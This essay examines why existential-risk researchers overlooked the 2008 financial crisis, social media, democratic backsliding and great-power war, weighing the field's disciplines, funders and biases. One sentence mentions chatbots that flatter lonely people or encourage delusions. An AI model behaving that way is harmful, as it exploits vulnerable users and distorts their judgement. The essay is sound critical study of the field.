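Defenders of the old focus can reply, as Ord feared, that nearly everything becomes a risk factor, and that a field that studies everything has no focus. The risk-factor calculation partly answers this objection, because a problem must be likely, must noticeably change the odds of existential catastrophe, and must be something that extra work can affect. Great-power war passes the first two tests on Ord's figures, but most of the other candidates have never had even this rough a check.

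The most serious reply is that the size of the effect is guesswork. If the illustrative disruption lifts existential risk by one percentage point, it adds 0.6 points. If it lifts the risk by a hundredth of a point, it adds 0.006, which is less than the natural hazards add. Nobody has evidence that could tell these cases apart. Even the direction can be unclear, since a long slump might make governments less willing to cooperate but might also slow spending on dangerous technology. Beard, Holt and colleagues met the same problem with the indirect effects of climate change in *Assessing Climate Change’s Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They wrote that there is no way to verify the popular claim that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity.

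Estimates of direct risks are guesses too. Those for AI run from under 1% among superforecasters to Ord's 10%, and the field worked on AI despite that range. It would be inconsistent to demand firmer evidence for a financial crisis than for superintelligence, though a risk factor does require one more guess, about how the disruption affects the main danger.

Lesser disasters already have their own experts, and existential-risk researchers are right not to duplicate their work, but those experts don't necessarily study how their subject affects existential risk. A central bank has no reason to study whether a banking crisis would make a nuclear stand-off more dangerous. A few existential-risk researchers could have studied this without becoming experts on banking, just as Cambridge researchers studied how misinformation might affect the response to a pandemic.

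### Which misses does the explanation fit?

A focus on extinction fits well as an explanation for missing the financial crisis, since Bostrom had explicitly excluded recessions from his subject. But Bostrom and Cirkovic's book included disasters costing $10 trillion in its scope and still left out banking, so that focus can't be the whole reason.

The focus on extinction also explains much of the delay on social media. Even Vendrov and Nixon recommended work on news feeds mainly as practice for controlling advanced AI. The field's first long study of the political side of social media came from Cambridge, where researchers had begun to study vulnerability as well as extinction-level hazards. This is some evidence that a wider focus helps, but a wider focus is unlikely to have made anyone worry about Facebook in 2008.

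The focus on extinction seems to have drawn attention away from the early stages of democratic backsliding. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan wrote about lasting world tyranny, because only a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. The gradual weakening of courts and newspapers was too small to count as a catastrophe and too ordinary to interest the book's other contributors.

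Great-power war is a poor example of a disaster hidden by the focus on extinction. On Ord's figures, maxipok was a reason to study it, so researchers and donors who neglected it did not apply their own argument thoroughly enough. The focus on extinction shows more clearly in their preference for studying the aftermath of a nuclear war over its causes.

AI is the clearest exception. Researchers paid more attention to it than to any other danger, largely because they thought it could end humanity, but they still pictured it wrongly. The focus on extinction may have encouraged them to imagine the most powerful possible machine and skip the weaker ones that would come first. But it did not prevent a better forecast, since Christiano, who also worried about catastrophe from advanced AI, came close to describing the technology in 2016. It probably did leave the field unprepared for chatbots that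 flatter lonely people or encourage delusions, because nobody expected those harms to cause extinction.

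## Whether the field's disciplines and culture explain the misses

The focus on extinction explains only some of the misses, and critics also blame the researchers' backgrounds. They argue that philosophers led the field and relied on thought experiments and subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly someone believes something rather than how often it has happened. In their view, these methods suit dangers that can be found by reasoning alone, such as a machine with the wrong goal. The methods are much less useful for spotting trouble in banks, courts or armies, where it helps to know how institutions work and how they have failed before. Critics would therefore expect the field to miss dangers that an economist, a political scientist or a historian could have seen.

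This explanation could be wrong because philosophers may not have dominated the field, their methods may not have caused the misses, or the specialists may have missed just as much.

### Who led, who wrote and who paid

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, ends with short biographies of its 26 contributors. Sorted by main occupation, they divide like this:

| Discipline | Contributors |
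|---|---|
| Physics, astronomy and climate physics | 9 |
| Life, earth and medical sciences | 4 |
| Engineering, insurance and technology | 4 |
| Security and arms control | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Law and economics | 1 |
| Sociology | 1 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |

Some contributors fit in more than one row. The astrophysicist Christopher Chyba, for example, had also worked on national security at the White House. Bostrom, the only philosopher, also had a background in physics and computational neuroscience. All 26 contributors were men, and none was a historian.

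Economics was better represented than the critics' account suggests. Caplan and Hanson are economists, and Richard Posner is an American judge known for applying economics to law. Caplan mostly researched why voters hold mistaken beliefs, and he had just finished a book on it, but his chapter was about lasting tyranny. Posner's chapter was about public policy towards catastrophes in general, and in 2009 he published *A Failure of Capitalism*, a book on the financial crisis. Bostrom and Cirkovic therefore had contributors who could have written about bank runs or bad voting, but their book has no chapter on either.

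Philosophers had more influence on the field's direction than on this book's contents. Bostrom ran the Oxford institute, which was part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Ord and MacAskill, who wrote two of the field's most widely read books, are Oxford philosophers. Leadership elsewhere was more mixed. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, founded the Cambridge centre. The physicist Max Tegmark has led the Future of Life Institute.

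The best evidence on the field's later writing comes from *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025). In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents that mention global catastrophic risk or existential risk, and found 3,437. Their software grouped the documents by the sources they cited in common, giving less weight to widely cited sources. They discarded irrelevant groups, such as papers that use "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness, and kept ten groups containing about 1,100 documents.

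The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It began with fairly philosophical discussions and later spread to practical subjects such as food security. AI is now the largest subject, with climate change close behind. Other groups of documents include pandemics, biotechnology, governance and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits). No group is about finance, elections, the news media or war. Jehn and colleagues thought it notable that even nuclear war had no group of its own.

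Vocabulary may explain part of this gap, since an arms control expert can spend a career on nuclear war without using either search term. The work on food security also touches on nuclear war, because part of it is about feeding people after a nuclear winter. Still, the field had taken in many new disciplines by 2023 without forming a group on war or finance, so adding disciplines did not fill those gaps by itself.

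The authors are a narrow group in other ways. About 60% of the publications come from the United States and Britain. Around 75% of the authors are men, as estimated by software from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Many of those ten work at four small organisations. Jehn and colleagues did not sort authors by discipline, and their catalogue leaves out most of the field's blog posts, where much of its debate takes place.

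The field's money came mainly from people who had made fortunes in technology. Cremer and Kemp (2021, *Democratising Risk*) added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's database on 1 December 2021 and found $196 million for work on AI (not all of it about existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. Open Philanthropy's founders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin financed a $25 million AI safety programme there.

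### Cremer and Kemp's case, and the replies

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They argued that one way of thinking, which they called the techno-utopian approach, had dominated their own field from the start. The approach combines transhumanism with two moral views. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future.

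They consider each of these a minority view, and the combination even rarer. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

This could lead to misses in the following way:

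1. The approach defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of a technologically advanced future, so a disaster that leaves that future open counts for little.
2. To show that a danger belongs on the list, a researcher needs a plausible story that runs from the first event to the end. Such stories are easiest to tell about things that do not exist yet, because no data contradict them.
3. AI therefore ranks above climate change, and weak institutions appear at best as risk factors.
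4. Colleagues who share the same outlook, and depend on the same few donors, have little reason to object.

Cremer and Kemp wrote that a field searching for the one hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They also complained of thin peer review. Some of the work that dismissed climate change as an existential risk had never been through a journal, and one piece was a Google Doc. Alternative frameworks attracted little notice. In May 2021, a 2018 framework by Liu and colleagues had 24 citations, while two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 between them. Bostrom's papers had been out longer, and Cremer and Kemp called the comparison imperfect.

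Some critics wanted the field to recruit people with different beliefs and to submit its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They drew partly on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who simulated problem-solvers with different search methods. Teams chosen at random slightly outperformed teams of the best individuals, because the best individuals used similar methods and got stuck in the same places. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem based on this work has almost no bearing on real groups.

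For forecasts, a simpler result applies. If a group averages its members' probabilities, and error means the Brier score, then

error of the average = average error of the members − variance of their forecasts

Recruiting from another discipline helps if its members make fewer mistakes, or different ones, and that has to be checked for each subject. Suppose two philosophers each give a crash a 5% chance, and the crash happens. The squared error of their average forecast is 0.95², or 0.90. If an economist who says 45% replaces one of them, the average rises to 25% and the error falls by 0.34, to 0.75², or 0.56. Of that improvement, 0.30 comes from the economist being closer to the truth and only 0.04 from the two disagreeing. If the economist had also said 5%, the error would have stayed at 0.90.

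Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some people who saw drafts of *Democratising Risk* replied that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate. She added that some of the same people had tried to stop the paper because it might offend funders. This is one side's account, but if accurate, it undermines the claim that the field welcomed criticism. However, nearly two dozen people commented on the draft, and Beard and a co-editor reprinted the paper in 2024 near the front of an anthology of the field's key texts.

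Others doubt that the three beliefs matter much in practice. Scott Alexander pointed out in 2022 that anyone who expects AI to kill people now alive has reason enough to work on it, without any theory about the far future. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type. They accept that not every publication that draws on it explicitly supports every part, but they say the most widely read ones contain many of its elements. If the beliefs are only weakly linked to researchers' daily work, they explain less about which subjects the field left out.

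The method Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp proposed in "Democratising Risk" (2021) would have had mixed results. They thought the field ranked AI too high because the argument that it could cause extinction was speculative, and they proposed a plausibility test to keep money and attention from going to fanciful dangers. A funder who took this advice might well have cut AI work eleven months before ChatGPT appeared, although Cremer and Kemp did not predict that AI would stall. They also complained that researchers hardly ever discussed stopping a dangerous technology, and fifteen months later the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

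The method would have done better on democracy. Cremer and Kemp warned of "response risk", the harm that measures against a danger can do. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, and they used such powers more in 2020 than in any earlier year. Cremer and Kemp cited a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders had wider emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. This would have led a researcher to look at courts and parliaments as well as future world governments. They offer less on finance, since they wrote that experts struggle to forecast national output even one year ahead.

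### Forgetting that people react

Forecasters of every background tend to overlook how people respond to a danger. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, called one form of this mistake "sleepwalk bias". He thinks people too often assume that others will walk into a disaster without trying to avoid it. His examples include Marx, who did not expect the ruling classes to act to prevent revolution, and the Y2K computer bug, which programmers worked hard to fix before 2000.

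Schubert gives two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will try to stop it. People also confuse predictions ("this will happen") with warnings ("this will happen unless someone acts"). The prediction gets more attention because it is blunter, and if it prompts people to prevent the outcome, it turns out to be false.

Suppose a threat has a 40% chance of arising, and people who foresee it stop it three times out of four. The chance of disaster is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, but a forecaster who ignores their response will put it at 40%.

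Cremer and Kemp accused the field's best-known writers of a similar mistake, treating new technologies as inevitable. Yet after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon as a weapon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty against hostile changes to the environment seems to have stopped most research of that kind. They also noted that researchers who were willing to ban dangerous experiments on viruses seldom suggested the same for AI. If governments can sometimes stop a technology, forecasts that ignore this will be too pessimistic.

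But reactions can also make things worse. One reader replied to Schubert by citing disasters that people had expected somebody to prevent, including the First World War and the crash of 2008. Before the crash, traders took more risks because they believed central banks had learned to prevent recessions. When the losses came, lenders made the crisis worse by refusing to lend. A forecaster who ignored how people would react in 2008 would have been too optimistic.

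Schubert later added a list of conditions under which sleepwalking is more likely:

- The disaster comes too fast for anyone to respond.
- It is hard to tell whether it is coming at all, as with the financial crisis and perhaps with advanced AI.
- People can see it but care more about immediate problems, as with climate change.
- Conflict, or the hope that others will pay, prevents cooperation, as before the First World War.
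- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

Schubert still believed that people overestimate sleepwalking more often than they underestimate it. Another reader replied that testing this would take a representative sample of warnings and their outcomes, which nobody in the discussion had. Schubert mostly cites disasters that did not happen, while his critics mostly cite ones that did.

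At the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, gave extinction researchers a reason to expect societies to drift unprepared into very rare catastrophes. Societies learn to manage shared resources such as fisheries because they see them run down and can try again, but very rare catastrophes give no such early signs. The argument works well for asteroids but not for banks, since countries had centuries of experience with bank failures and still let the banking system become fragile.

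Thought experiments may encourage the mistake, because they usually change one thing and hold the rest of the world still. Gloor found a similar mistake in the field's AI forecasts, which left out the public's alarm and the companies' habits. But American intelligence agencies, which do not rely on thought experiments, misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. Economists have known since at least 1976, when Robert Lucas made the point famous, that people change their behaviour when policy changes, yet most of them missed the 2008 financial crisis.

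### Hughes and Rayner

Two speakers at the conference warned that ideas about catastrophe follow old cultural patterns. The sociologist James Hughes, who wrote a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, spoke about millennialism, the belief that a total transformation of the world is near. This belief appears in many cultures, and he said it distorts judgement through too much optimism, too much pessimism, fatalism, and faith in a saviour. He saw the same habits in secular predictions that technology will soon bring paradise or ruin. Hughes was not a hostile outsider, since he was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association.

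Steve Rayner, an Oxford anthropologist, said that in prophecies of doom a force greater than ordinary human beings, such as gods, ancestors or nature, intervenes in human affairs. The prophecies also carry a moral demand, either to change one's ways before it is too late or to build a better order afterwards. He compared medieval sects, the cargo cults of twentieth-century Melanesia, far-left groups and modern environmentalism, and asked what social conditions make such predictions believable. Modern versions are presented as having a scientific basis, he said, but keep the traditional features.

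Some of the field's writing fits this pattern closely. Early accounts of superintelligence describe a being far above humanity, a sudden turning point, and a future that will be either ruinous or glorious, depending on whether a few people get the being's goals right. Someone used to such stories would probably not notice a country losing its independent judges one by one, or a chatbot that flatters its users.

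The resemblance does not show that any particular fear is mistaken. Predictions of nuclear war also described fire from the sky and a ruined Earth, and the weapons were real. Hughes advised learning to recognize these distortions in order to separate them from sober assessments of risk. The field gave Hughes a lecture and a chapter in which to make this warning, but for years afterwards its writers still commonly expected a single machine to gain decisive power suddenly.

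### Would specialists have seen more?

An economist picked at random in 2007 would probably have reassured the field about the risk of a financial crisis, just as IMF staff reassured governments. Economic history was more useful. In January 2008, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared the United States with eighteen banking crises in rich countries since the Second World War and found that it showed most of the warning signs of a severe crisis. Their paper was public six months before the Oxford conference. A specialist in past banking crises would have helped a great deal, but the organisers would have had to know which kind of specialist to ask.

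**Social media.** No discipline had much to offer in 2008, when hardly anyone thought Facebook was a political danger. Political scientists could have alerted the field from about 2016, though they would also have said that the measured effects were small or disputed. The field's first long study of the subject had a lead author, Seger, with a doctorate in the philosophy of science. Her team recruited experts in disinformation and crisis response, which suggests that whom a philosopher consults can matter more than whether a philosopher is in charge.

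**Democratic backsliding.** Specialists would have helped most with this miss. Lawyers and political scientists explained what was happening in Hungary as it happened, and anyone could read them. The field had an expert on voters, Caplan, but he hardly touched on backsliding.

The hypothesis fails badly for great-power war, because the field already had the relevant specialists but lacked money and staff for the work. At least four of the book's 26 contributors, including Chyba, had worked on nuclear weapons or terrorism. Cirincione, another of these specialists, was less worried about a global nuclear war than Rees, an astronomer, was. Intelligence agencies foresaw the invasion of Ukraine because they had secret information, not because they had studied a particular subject.

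More AI researchers would not have improved the field's forecasts of AI, since most of them expected slower progress than happened. Economists could have helped the field foresee how companies would sell the technology. In an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, Hanson argued that advanced AI would develop gradually, with many firms learning from one another, rather than in one project that suddenly pulled ahead. So far he has been closer to the truth on this point. But he also expected that computer copies of human brains would probably come first, and he underestimated how far one general method could go.

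The habit of reasoning about things that do not exist yet also helped the field. Researchers who considered only dangers with past cases would have taken backsliding more seriously in 2012, but they would have had little reason to study advanced AI before it arrived.

### Other explanations

Other forecasters also have poor records, so the field can be excused for failing to predict dates or election results, but not for failing to study a subject at all. A researcher can write about what happens when banks stop lending to one another without predicting the year it will happen.

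The field's small size is a better explanation for the gaps in 2008. In 2010 it still produced only about ten documents, fewer than one for each of the thirteen dangers that had a chapter in the book. Its small size had a visible effect again in 2020, when Jehn and colleagues found that publications on pandemics rose while those on every other subject fell or stayed level, probably because researchers had switched topics. But by 2023 the field was publishing about fifteen times as much as in 2010, so size no longer explains why so little of its work was about finance or war.

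Funders' choices explain more of the later pattern. Open Philanthropy gave large sums only from about 2015, so it cannot have caused the omissions of 2008, but it can help explain why nuclear work stayed small while AI work grew. Researchers may have avoided criticising social media because of Moskovitz's connection with Facebook. No public evidence shows that he discouraged such work, and the field was silent on the subject before his money arrived. Even so, researchers can avoid offending a donor without being told to, and Cremer's account suggests that some of them worried about this.

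Fear of looking partisan is a plausible reason for the field's caution about American democracy after 2016. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 72% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right, so any work on Donald Trump's government was likely to look partisan. But this fear does not explain why the field ignored Hungary between 2010 and 2015, when few donors or members of Congress would have objected.
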